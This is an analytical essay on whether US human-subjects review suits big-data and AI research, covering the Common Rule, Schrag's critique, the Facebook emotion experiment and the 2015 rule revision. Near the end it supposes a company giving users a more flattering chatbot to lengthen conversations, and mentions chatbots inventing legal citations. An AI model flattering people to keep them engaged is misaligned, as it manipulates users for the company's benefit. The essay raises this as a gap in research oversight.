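# Does US human-subjects review fit AI and big-data research?

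## What US research review covers, and Schrag's case against its spread

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve covered research on people before the research starts. Many universities and hospitals run their own, and independent boards review studies for a fee. Boards apply the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, which dates from 1991. Researchers who mine large datasets or build AI systems often study people they never meet, and scholars disagree about whether the rule suits such work, with some wanting less review and others more. They dispute whether the rule covers this research at all, which harms a board may consider, and whether review protects people well enough to justify the burden. Social scientists who did interviews and fieldwork argued about the same questions decades earlier.

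### How the rule came about and what it reaches

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to change how review boards work, traces the review system to the Tuskegee Syphilis Study. From 1932 to 1972, researchers with the US Public Health Service followed 600 African-American men, 399 of whom had syphilis. They misled the men and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The scandal helped prompt Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report named three principles, which were respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, dates the rule to 1991, when the Department of Health and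 Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies adopted a shared text. They revised it heavily in 2017.

An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes, reject it, or suspend it once it is under way. University officials may stop a study the board has approved but may not allow one it has rejected. Under expedited review, the chair or one experienced member can approve a study alone if it is of a listed kind and poses only minimal risk, meaning no more than that of daily life or routine examinations. A researcher can respond to a rejection in person or in writing, but IFP points out that there is no formal appeal.

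Whether a project needs any of this depends on a series of tests. It must first be research, which the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that counts its own infections to run its wards better is not doing research in this sense. Since the 2017 revision, the definition has also excluded journalism, oral history and historical scholarship about specific individuals, along with public health surveillance and some police and national security work.

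The research must also involve a human subject. This is a living person from whom the researcher gets information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes. Private information covers behavior that people reasonably expect nobody to record, and facts they gave for a specific purpose and expect to stay private, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher may "readily" ascertain whose it is. So a researcher who receives old records without names usually has no human subjects, even if the records are numerous and intimate. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a genome sequence falls outside the rule once the name and address are removed.

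Some human-subjects research is exempt from most of the rule's requirements. This includes anonymous surveys and interviews. Brief, harmless behavioral experiments on adults who agree beforehand are also exempt, provided the data are anonymous, harmless if disclosed, or subject to a limited IRB check on privacy. So is much secondary research, which reuses data first collected for another purpose. A researcher may use identifiable private information without IRB approval if it is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identifiers and promises not to contact or re-identify anyone.

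Finally, the rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, which leaves out most research that private companies fund themselves. The Food and Drug Administration has parallel rules for drug and device trials, regardless of who funds them. Most prominent medical journals also ask for IRB approval. Universities have sent unfunded projects to their boards too, though the law doesn't require it, so a political scientist with no grant may still need permission under the university's own policy.

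For research that is not exempt, the board must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that may result. In counting risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). This long-range effects clause makes the weighing lopsided, because the value of the knowledge to society counts as a benefit but the damage it may do to society does not count as a risk. Suppose a study links an illness to a neighborhood, and insurers then raise premiums for everyone who lives there. The board should consider what happens to subjects if their records leak, but not the higher premiums. The clause also helps researchers, since it gives a board no grounds to block a study because its members dislike the policies that might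 follow.

### The catheter checklist

The Belmont Report separates research from practice. Practice is work a doctor or other professional does solely to help a patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, and it needs no IRB review even when it is dangerous. Research tests a hypothesis or adds to general knowledge. Some activities combine the two, such as when a hospital tries out a better routine and measures the results. The commission wanted any activity with an element of research to be reviewed.

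The best-known case of this kind is a project led by Peter Pronovost, a critical care physician at Johns Hopkins University. His team and a group of Michigan hospitals adopted five steps for using catheters in intensive care: wash hands, wear full protective covering, disinfect the skin, avoid the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer need. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham, Berenholtz and colleagues, 2006) reported data from 103 intensive care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one catheter in one patient for one day) to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by months 16 to 18.

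Pronovost recalled in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* that the researchers had meant to ask for expedited review, but the Johns Hopkins board told them that the project was quality improvement and exempt. After the paper came out, someone complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the Common Rule. In November 2007 OHRP found that the project had broken the rule. According to Pronovost, OHRP initially held that the team needed consent from every patient and approval at each of 67 hospitals.

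The decision stopped the collection and reporting of data. Hospital Infection Control's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down* (2008), despite its headline, quoted the Michigan hospital association as explaining that hospitals could go on using the checklist as normal care. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, therefore overstated the effect when he wrote in the *New York Times* that the government had shut the program down. He called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" and also wrote that Johns Hopkins had to halt plans to take the program to New Jersey and Rhode Island, which would be a more serious consequence.

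In February 2008 the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) closed the case. In a letter to the hospital association, it added that the original work would likely have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of informed consent. The rule had therefore always allowed a lighter review, which a leading university's board had missed. Pronovost then asked about using the same checklist in other states. In *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008), OHRP answered that the rule would not apply to the checklist there, because those hospitals were adopting it only to improve care. It would apply if someone had started the program for research, or had "altered or controlled" it to answer a research question. A hospital thus needs review if it sets out to learn whether an untried routine works, but not if it imposes the routine on every patient and measures nothing.

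People often say the checklist saved more than 1,500 lives and $175 million in 18 months. Those estimates come from a 2007 *New Yorker* article by Gawande, quoted by Lean Blog (2007). *A Success Story in American Health Care*, which Herzer and Seshamani wrote for HHS, gives the same number of lives but raises the savings to $200 million. The published infection data do not support figures that high. The units reported 375,757 catheter-days during the study. At the starting mean of 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, that comes to about 2,900 infections. Preventing all of them would save $52 million at the $18,000 per infection that Herzer and Seshamani use. Hospital Infection Control cites higher figures of $45,000 per patient and up to 28,000 deaths for every 80,000 infections, which would bring the savings to $130 million and about 1,000 lives. These estimates are rough because the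 starting mean is an average across units, not a pooled rate. The Michigan project also worked on pneumonia in ventilated patients, which may explain part of the gap.

The Michigan study also had no control group. When Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, tried to replicate it in 223 English units, infections fell in the control hospitals too, which suggests that care was improving anyway. Pronovost and others later used Medicare records to compare deaths in Michigan with deaths in other hospitals. The Hospitalist reported that between months 13 and 22, the odds of death were 0.76 times their earlier level in Michigan and 0.84 times in the comparison group. The project probably saved lives, though fewer than the slogan implies. No one has shown that the pause in data collection caused any deaths.

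### Schrag's argument

Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, provided critics of review with a history in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), which covers IRBs and the social sciences from 1965 to 2009. Schrag described the book's origins in an interview (Townsend and Schrag 2011). His university made him take an ethics course before he could interview anyone, and the course presented the Belmont principles as the basis of all research on people. When he read the Belmont Report itself, he found a footnote in which the commission "specifically declines to make any policy determination" about social experimentation.

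Schrag found in the archives that officials had discussed reviewing social science since the mid-1960s, though he had expected to trace the trouble to a new reading of old rules in the 1990s. By the late 1970s, officials had deliberately made social science subject to board review, though some regulators believed that Congress had never given their department that power. Schrag describes the commission that shaped the system as a group of physicians, psychologists and ethicists who knew little about social science. Hundreds of social scientists protested. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, led a campaign that helped win exemptions in 1981 for some surveys and for interviews with public officials.

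The relief was partial, and events in medicine undid much of it. IFP recounts that after deaths in clinical research, HHS suspended or restricted federally funded studies at eight hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. HHS inspectors often focused more on paperwork than on ethics, so universities hired compliance staff and documented everything. Schrag blames the design of the system more than any single board. He told Townsend that boards face severe penalties for letting a bad study through, but hardly anyone questions them for stopping a good one.

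In *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, Schrag (2011) gathered complaints from researchers in several countries. One committee member told a graduate student to turn her face away from anyone in a group who had not consented to being observed. Irena Grugulis, who wanted to observe how people learned skills at a computer games company, was told to get written consent from about 250 workers and from the baristas who served them coffee. When Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers, his board objected that prisoners cannot freely consent and that the interviews might expose accomplices to arrest.

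Schrag had better evidence on inconsistency. Eighteen committee chairs given the same proposal gave widely different answers. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed three university boards, found that all three judged proposals partly by the number of spelling and typing errors. In a survey of ethnographers, only 8 percent believed that the changes their committees wanted would protect the people they studied, and 32 percent thought the changes would hurt those people.

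Schrag found little evidence that reviewing social science prevents harm. Medicine had Tuskegee and dozens of other documented abuses, but nobody had shown anything comparable in social science, before or after review began. Stuart Plattner, who handled human-subjects questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of a respondent whom anthropological research had harmed. Schrag does report exceptions. For example, Sudhir Venkatesh, a sociologist studying a Chicago housing project, showed his notes on residents' secret earnings to two powerful neighbors, who used them for extortion. But Schrag argues that the boards don't deserve credit for the generally clean record, because there was little harm for them to prevent.

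Schrag also denies that avoiding harm is always the right aim. A researcher who watches managers keep a production line running beside a worker's corpse may well damage the company by publishing, but should be free to publish. Rules that protect a group can also hurt people inside it. Canada once required approval from Aboriginal band councils before interviews, so dissidents needed their opponents' permission to talk. Schrag told the Washington Monthly that boards are especially nervous about research on sexual minorities, and that keeping researchers away from gay teenagers may deny those teenagers findings that would help them.

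The book proposes removing social science from federal oversight altogether, according to the reviewer Ellen Marakowitz in the American Association of University Professors' *Regulated Research*. The article lays out milder options. Universities could have people from the same discipline do the reviewing, or exempt anyone who follows a standard template for low-risk work. An outside reader could check a manuscript for harmful passages before publication, when the researcher knows what it contains. Legislators could shield research notes from subpoena. Schrag also praised Finland's advisory board, which wanted review only for projects with one of six specific features, such as physical intervention. He did not choose among these options, but he put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the present system.

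### Replies, and what anyone has measured

Marakowitz, an anthropologist who sits on Columbia University's IRB, admired the history in Schrag's book but thought it gave too little credence to real risks. Schrag holds that the gravest threat to confidentiality is a government subpoena. Marakowitz objects that he never mentions the certificate of confidentiality, which a board can require and which protects sensitive data from subpoenas. She also reports that several students who had resented the review process told her afterwards that it had made them think harder about the people they studied. Their experience is a good reason to make researchers write down the risks before they start, but a weaker reason to let a committee stop them.

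Defenders of review also have a standard example, Laud Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* (1970). Humphreys observed men having sex in public toilets while posing as a participant, and used their license plates to identify them. Schrag replies that such covert work is rare, and that there is no evidence that a committee of researchers has better moral judgment than the researcher. He is right that such work is rare, but strangers are now easier to trace from a single identifier, and the rarity of covert fieldwork in 1970 is poor evidence about research on large datasets.

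Schrag's evidence is also incomplete, because researchers publish their horror stories but don't blog about a study that a board cleared in a week. In a sentence Marakowitz quotes from his book, Schrag concedes that nobody can measure the research lost to review, but says that society clearly has fewer books and articles because of it. Defenders of review lack data too. Christine Grady, a bioethicist whom Schrag cites, acknowledged in 2010 that nobody systematically collects data on research risks or even has a reliable count of participants. Without that information, a low number of known injuries could mean that the boards work, that the research was safe anyway, or that injured people did not complain.

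The burdens of review are easier to measure than its benefits, and most of the measurements come from medicine. IFP draws on a review of 52 primary studies that found wide differences in speed and judgment between boards, even on identical protocols. In a trial of influenza vaccines, sites that accepted a central board's decision got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 at the others. By one estimate, delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, led to several thousand deaths. That estimate depends on the treatments having worked, which no board could have known beforehand, and it is a poor guide to the effects of delaying an interview study. None of this research measures how much harm the boards prevent.

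### The burden critique in 2025 and 2026

Schrag's proposed remedy, that Congress remove social science from the boards' jurisdiction, still has supporters. Willy Chertman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Institutional Review Boards Should be Curtailed* in 2022, credits Schrag's book for the idea. IFP's proposal, which uses grant figures for 2025, would keep the rule's coverage but let researchers choose their reviewer. Universities usually require their staff to use the in-house board, although federal rules do not. IFP would require any institution with federal research money to accept the decision of any qualified outside board that a researcher picks. It would also stop universities from paying for their boards out of grant overheads, so that researchers could see and compare prices.

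IFP's most striking case is a rare-disease study that used only samples already in a biobank. Approval took two and a half years, including six months before a university-employed writer finished a first draft. An independent board that saw an anonymized description told IFP that the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the decision would have taken about seven days and cost $1,105. The evidence for IFP's broader comparison is weaker. IFP compared review times from 2009 to 2011 at one veterans' hospital with those of a single independent board, and relied on informal conversations to conclude that the hospital was typical.

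One worry is that boards competing for customers will approve studies too readily. IFP replies that all boards are subject to the same federal rules, that a failed audit can put an independent board out of business, and that independent boards already handled 48 percent of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. It also notes that university boards have their own conflicts of interest, since they judge colleagues who bring in grants. These points are reasonable, but the safeguard they rely on is federal inspection, and in the same proposal IFP rejects closer audits of university boards because the government lacks the capacity to do them. Inspecting a few large independent boards would be easier than inspecting thousands of small ones, but it would still need funding.

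Tapscott (2025), in *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* (*Global Perspectives*), doubts that better boards would help social science. She argues that medical researchers broadly agree on what counts as a benefit, while disagreeing about it is part of social scientists' work. From four real controversies, she concludes that a committee's verdict reflects the views of its members and their institution, and that nobody can say it makes research more ethical. If she is right, the same would be true of faster or more specialized boards. She would limit review boards' authority to certify social and political research as ethical, and asks whether the system is worth continued investment.

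Her argument is strongest when people disagree about whether exposing a company, or unsettling a community's picture of itself, does good or harm. It is weaker when the injury is plain. The residents whose earnings Venkatesh disclosed knew they had lost money, whether or not anyone agreed on a theory of social benefit. A board could have raised the right concern just by asking who would see the notes.

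## The Facebook emotion experiment and the dispute of 2014

In June 2014 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published an experiment that Facebook had run on 689,003 of its users without telling them. Schrag's complaints were mostly about boards that obstructed harmless interviews, but here researchers altered what people saw and published the results without any IRB having weighed the risks.

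### What Facebook did to the feeds

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether people catch moods from what their friends write online. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the study. Laboratory experiments had already shown that moods pass between people who meet. Some writers thought that friends' happy posts on Facebook had the opposite effect, making readers feel worse by comparison.

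The experiment ran from January 11 to 18, 2012, on people who used Facebook in English. It changed the News Feed, the page where users see a selection of their friends' posts. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user's ID, of being left out each time the feed loaded. For another group, negative posts were left out in the same way. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear when the feed loaded again. The experiment did not affect private messages.

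Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost posts at random. The controls had to differ because 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 percent a negative one. Hiding a tenth of a user's positive posts removed about 4.7 percent of the feed, so the matching control user also lost about 4.7 percent of posts.

Kramer then measured the share of positive and negative words in users' status updates. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by one in every 1,000 compared with the controls, and negative words rose by four in 10,000. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by seven in 10,000 and positive words rose by six in 10,000. Participants who posted anything wrote about 200 words each that week, on average, so the largest of these effects was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The change in how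 much people wrote was more noticeable, as those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 percent fewer words.

The paper argues that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's size, and that the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But word counts are an indirect measure of mood, even if they correlate with how people say they feel. For example, someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back good news out of tact. The experiment showed that Facebook could slightly change what people wrote, but it is weaker evidence that Facebook made anyone sad.

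### Why no board reviewed it

Facebook was a private company spending its own money, so the Common Rule did not apply to it. But Cornell, like most universities, had promised to apply the rule to all its human-subjects research, whoever paid for it. It therefore had to decide whether its researchers were "engaged" in such research.

Cornell's statement of June 30, 2014 said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never user data. The university's IRB had therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that it had nothing to review. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who became the experiment's best-known defender, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*.

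PNAS could still have insisted on approval from the author's IRB and a statement that participants had consented, since its own policy required both. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, had worried about this. In emails collected in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), she told reporters that the authors had said they had Cornell's approval because the data were a "pre-existing dataset". She decided that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's board.

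Her account spread quickly. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment?* quoted an early version of an Atlantic article in which Fiske said that a local board had approved the study. The updated article, Robinson Meyer's *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (2014), reported that the experiment took place before anyone consulted an IRB. Two years later, Metcalf and Crawford still wrote in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* that Cornell's board had "granted approval" for Hancock's role.

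That is misleading, because approval would mean a board had weighed the risks to users and accepted them. Cornell's board had decided only that the project was outside its remit. Verma writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the authors told PNAS this when they prepared the paper, and Cornell later confirmed it. Fiske probably mistook a finding that no review was necessary for a favorable review.

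The accounts of who did what don't match either. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with analyzing the data. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory took part in "initial discussions", analyzed results and helped write the paper. If Hancock and Guillory helped design the experiment, they were involved before the dataset existed. Cornell may still have been right about the law, because the rule's definition of a human subject depends on who intervenes with people or obtains identifiable information about them, and Facebook did both. If so, a professor can help plan an experiment on people without his university's board reviewing it.

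Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published the expression of concern in July 2014. He wrote that Facebook was not obliged to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using Facebook's data. He also expressed concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. PNAS did not retract the paper. Verma acknowledged that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, and Facebook's exemption hardly explains why the journal did not hold the paper to that policy.

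### Consent and "IRB laundering"

According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The paper on the experiment claimed that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy amounted to informed consent. Under the Common Rule, consent normally requires telling people the study's purpose and risks, and that they may refuse to take part. Facebook's users did not know they were in a study, so they could not refuse. Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* added that people can reasonably regard being experimented on without their consent as a harm, regardless of any effect on their mood.

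James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, turned these objections into a legal argument. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann 2015), he pointed out that academics who ran such an experiment at a university would typically need both informed consent and IRB approval. Facebook and its academic partners had neither. His main worry was what he called "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids review, even unintentionally, by passing enough of the work to an unregulated one. For example, if a professor suggests an experiment and a company runs it and returns only the totals, the university has nothing to review on Cornell's reasoning.

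Grimmelmann also argued that the experiment was illegal in Maryland. He told the state's attorney general, Doug Gansler, that a 2002 state law requires informed consent and ethics review for any research on human subjects. Gansler said that his office would look into it (CBS News, *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*). MediaPost reported that Grimmelmann and a colleague, Henry, accused the dating site OkCupid of breaking the same law. OkCupid had told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite.

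Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* objected that this reading would put companies in many industries at legal risk for basic product tests. The objection goes too far if Maryland follows the federal definition of research, which excludes tests meant only to improve a product. But that definition also leaves a loophole, since a company could avoid the law by keeping its results private.

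### The A/B illusion

Meyer thought the critics had overlooked what companies do when they don't experiment. An A/B test shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer 2015), she argued that people are often more suspicious of these tests than of a company that imposes one untested version on everybody. She called this mistake the "A/B illusion".

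Meyer's main example is a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. It comes from an op-ed she wrote with Christopher Chabris and discussed in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer 2015). The executive suspects that telling employees what colleagues their own age save would help. She could send everyone a letter with this information, or send everyone a letter without it, and few people would object to either. If she includes it in half the letters at random, she can find out whether it works, but this is the option that people call experimenting on employees without their consent. Meyer argues that if either letter would be acceptable for everyone, choosing between them by coin toss should not cause outrage.

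Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people who live with it, where asking for consent first would spoil the result. The argument doesn't cover experiments designed to extract more money from customers. Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, describes a casino company that set some slot machines to keep 7 percent of the money played instead of 5 percent. Customers used both kinds equally often, so the company switched all its machines to 7 percent and made more than $300 million at its customers' expense over the following decade.

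The Facebook study fits her argument less well than the letters do. Facebook had reason to find out whether its feed was making people unhappy, and Meyer thinks that a company that ignores such evidence is exploiting its users. But the coin-toss argument works only if it would be acceptable to give everyone either version. The paper presents the study as part of Facebook's routine testing of its ranking algorithm and doesn't suggest that the company might hide friends' good news from all its users. Many people would presumably have objected to that policy too.

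Survey evidence on the illusion is mixed. Meyer and colleagues later asked people to rate decisions by companies and other organizations. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* reported that many participants who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked for consent, but fewer than 1 percent raised consent when a leader imposed an untested policy on everyone. But *Critical Condition* concludes that people don't dislike a corporate experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. If so, some of the anger at Facebook may have been about hiding happy posts rather than about randomization.

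### Could a board have waived consent?

Meyer also argues that much company research would qualify for a waiver of consent under the Common Rule. If the Facebook study would have qualified, a board could lawfully have approved it without consent, which weakens the objection that subjects did not give it. The rule in force in 2012, reproduced in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*, set four conditions for a waiver: the research posed no more than minimal risk, the waiver would not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and subjects would receive additional information afterwards "whenever appropriate".

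Meyer has a good case on risk. Facebook filters everyone's feed every day, and the average effect was minute. The number of users doesn't change this, because a board judges minimal risk for each subject. But a small average can hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed. The paper mentions only one condition for entry, which is using Facebook in English. A careful board would probably have asked about teenagers and people with depression, and would have had to decide before anyone knew how small the effects were.

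The condition on rights and welfare is harder to apply. If losing the chance to consent always counted as an adverse effect on rights, no board could grant a waiver, so the condition must require something more. One possibility is the loss of a right to consent that state law guarantees, so Grimmelmann's reading of Maryland law is relevant here too.

Meyer is right that users who knew which posts were missing might have written differently. That justifies withholding the details, but it may not justify telling users nothing. She herself suggests that companies could ask users once, in general terms, to take part in future experiments, and test whether they had understood. The volunteers might differ from other users, so the results could have been somewhat less accurate. A review board could reasonably have found the study impracticable with full consent and still asked why Facebook had not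 sought general consent.

The study as Facebook ran it does worst at informing participants afterwards. Users found out from the news, more than two years later, and most never learned whether they had been in it. A message to each participant would have easily fixed this. Meyer agrees that Facebook should have debriefed its users and that the researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily, as do the ethicists who wrote a mostly favorable comment in *Nature* with her. One of them, Alex John London, said in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University that Facebook should have gone to an IRB although it apparently had no legal duty to.

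A board could therefore have approved a slightly different study. But a board grants a waiver by reviewing the plan and recording a finding, and the fact that it might have granted one does not replace that review. Meyer thinks outside review matters most when researchers don't ask for consent, because nobody else is in a position to object.

### Metcalf and Crawford's reply

Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, and Kate Crawford, of Microsoft Research, accept much of this, including that the rules fit A/B testing only loosely. The Belmont Report distinguished research from practice with doctors in mind, but data scientists' ordinary practice consists of repeated experiments.

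Metcalf and Crawford draw a different lesson from the poor fit. In their reading of history, medical researchers accepted binding rules and in return won enough public trust to largely regulate themselves. They argue that data scientists will need the same trust and must agree on transparent, enforceable norms to get it. Formal regulation is one way to do this, and it need not copy the Common Rule.

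This reading of the history is plausible, but they offer no evidence that the rules, rather than medicine's successes, produced the trust. They also make Meyer sound more hostile to oversight than she is. She would like companies to try several kinds of review board, ideally with outside members, and measure which works best. They disagree with her mainly about enforcement. Her proposals depend on companies volunteering, so a company that expects a board to say no can choose not to set one up.

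### Facebook's changes, and experiments on chatbot users

*Facebook Announces New Research Policies* (Meyer 2014) describes the policies Facebook announced in October 2014. The company promised more extensive review by a larger and more senior group of employees, with extra scrutiny for work on minors, on sensitive topics or with academics. It also said it would consider methods other than experiments. Meyer welcomed the commitment to keep publishing but said that nobody could judge the panel without knowing who sat on it, whether its members had training in research ethics, and when they would waive consent. She was most alarmed by the retreat from experiments, which are the best way to find out whether a product harms people.

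The panel consisted of insiders, and Facebook could change or abolish it at will. Companies might also respond to the scandal by keeping quiet about their experiments. According to a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, experiments to improve Facebook's own business attract less scrutiny than published ones, although they probably pose greater risks to users and bring smaller benefits to society.

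The law still has the same gap. In December 2026, an AI company that pays for its own experiments on chatbot users generally has no federal duty to send them to an IRB. It could give half its users a more flattering chatbot, measure how long they keep talking and publish a general finding about flattery without the IRB approval that a university professor would typically need for the same study. A trial of a chatbot as a medical device could need review under FDA rules, and a university partner might involve its own IRB, unless its researchers saw only the results, as Cornell's did. On Grimmelmann's reading, Maryland's law would cover the company too.

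President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments were among those who wanted the Common Rule to cover all human-subjects research. The prevailing objection, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, was that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially as most of the added studies would be low-risk. That objection is somewhat persuasive, because Google alone was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, according to Meyer's 2018 chapter, and no committee could discuss each of them. A committee could review the few that target moods, children or addictive behavior, which is roughly what Facebook said its panel would do.

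Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, thinks the problem is much larger than A/B tests. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes generative AI as an experiment on society. Companies release unfinished software, watch what people do with it and revise it, without any formal process for considering harm beforehand. Her examples include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing cases that don't exist. She wants regulators to define experimentation more broadly and hold companies accountable, whereas much current regulation leaves individuals to protect themselves.

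A release to everyone, with no comparison group, is not an experiment in the Common Rule's sense. It is closer to Meyer's A, a practice imposed without testing. Meyer and Taylor both think such releases get too little scrutiny, but Meyer wants more controlled testing, while Taylor wants someone to examine the release itself. An IRB is poorly suited to examining a release because it approves a plan for a defined group of subjects, and a release can affect people outside any such group. For example, a judge misled by a chatbot's invented citation may never have used the chatbot, so a consent form for its users would not have helped.

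## Metcalf and Crawford and the revision of the Common Rule, 2015 to 2019

The government was rewriting the Common Rule while lawyers and ethicists argued about Facebook. HHS asked the public for ideas in 2011, and in September 2015 HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a full draft. Under the draft, the rule would no longer have covered most research on public datasets. Metcalf and Crawford wrote their 2016 paper largely to oppose that change.

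### The 2015 proposal

HHS wanted the amount of review to match the risk, and argued that outdated requirements distracted boards from the studies that needed attention. Under its proposal, some research that needed IRB approval would become exempt, and some exempt research would become "excluded", which meant nobody at the university would have to check it.

Under the 1991 rule, research on existing records was already exempt if the records were public or if the researcher recorded nothing that identified anyone. The draft, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2015), would have excluded both kinds of study and extended the exclusion to data not yet collected. HHS reasoned that if information is already public, any risk in it "exists already", so review would add paperwork without protecting anyone. Researchers would decide for themselves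 whether their work qualified. HHS acknowledged that this assumed they would all decide accurately, and asked the public whether that was reasonable.

The draft was stricter about medical research. Researchers would generally have needed consent to study leftover blood or tissue, even if they could not tell whose it was. The draft would therefore have extended the rule to anonymous blood samples while removing public databases that contained people's names.

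HHS had some expert support for the data exclusion. In 2014, a National Academies panel recommended that research on public data not count as human-subjects research, provided that the people in the data had "no reasonable belief" that it revealed their private behavior. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society quotes this condition in *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data*. HHS's exclusion did not include it.

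### Metcalf and Crawford's argument

Metcalf and Crawford's case comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Under the Common Rule, whether a study needs review depends on what kind of data the researcher uses and how the researcher got it.
2. In data science, much of the risk comes from what researchers do with the data afterwards, especially when they combine sources.
3. A study can therefore endanger people even if every source it uses is public or anonymous.
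4. Such a study can escape review, either because it does not count as human-subjects research or because the rule excuses it.
5. So it is premature and potentially dangerous to exclude data science from review, and the rule should take account of how researchers use data.

Metcalf and Crawford give the example of a project that links one person's accounts on several social networks and analyzes the language to infer political views, sexual orientation or immigration status. Each post is public, but the person may have kept the accounts separate for a reason. Zimmer, in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, lists cases in which researchers and reporters identified supposedly anonymous people using ZIP codes, web searches or movie ratings.

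Metcalf and Crawford understated how permissive the draft was. They wrote that researchers using public data would have to promise not to re-identify anyone, but the draft required this only of researchers who qualified for the exclusion by recording data without identifiers. A researcher whose sources were public could identify people and still qualify.

Metcalf and Crawford call the people described in these datasets "data subjects", and ask who counts as one and what researchers owe them, but they don't answer either question. They leave open whether predicting something about a person is an intervention in that person's life, and whether linking two public records creates new data. They also leave open whether a data subject can be someone outside the dataset, such as a loan applicant whom a bank judges by a pattern in other people's records. They suggest that a fixed definition may be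 unnecessary and that the idea should develop along with research methods. That may suit scholars, but a review board has to decide whether a particular study is covered.

Zimmer describes a more usable alternative from Carpenter and Dittrich, who proposed in 2011 that boards look for "human-harming research" instead of human-subjects research. A board would ask whom a study could hurt, including people the researcher never interacts with. But this test has no obvious limit, since almost any finding about people could hurt someone.

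### The New York taxi data

Metcalf and Crawford's best example is a file of 173 million taxi rides released by New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission. It gave the time and place of each pickup and drop-off, along with the fare and tip. The commission had disguised the medallion numbers, which identify the cabs, by hashing them, a calculation that always turns the same number into the same code. There are so few possible medallion numbers that anyone could hash them all and look up the matches, and people soon identified the cabs this way.

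Suppose a sociologist with a federal grant had used the file to study tipping. The grant brings the project under the rule, and the project counts as research because it aims at general knowledge. The sociologist never speaks to a driver or passenger and changes nothing about their rides, so the study involves human subjects only if the file contains identifiable private information. The file has no passengers' names, and the medallion numbers look like gibberish. On a quick reading, the sociologist cannot readily tell who anyone is, so the study has no human subjects and needs no review.

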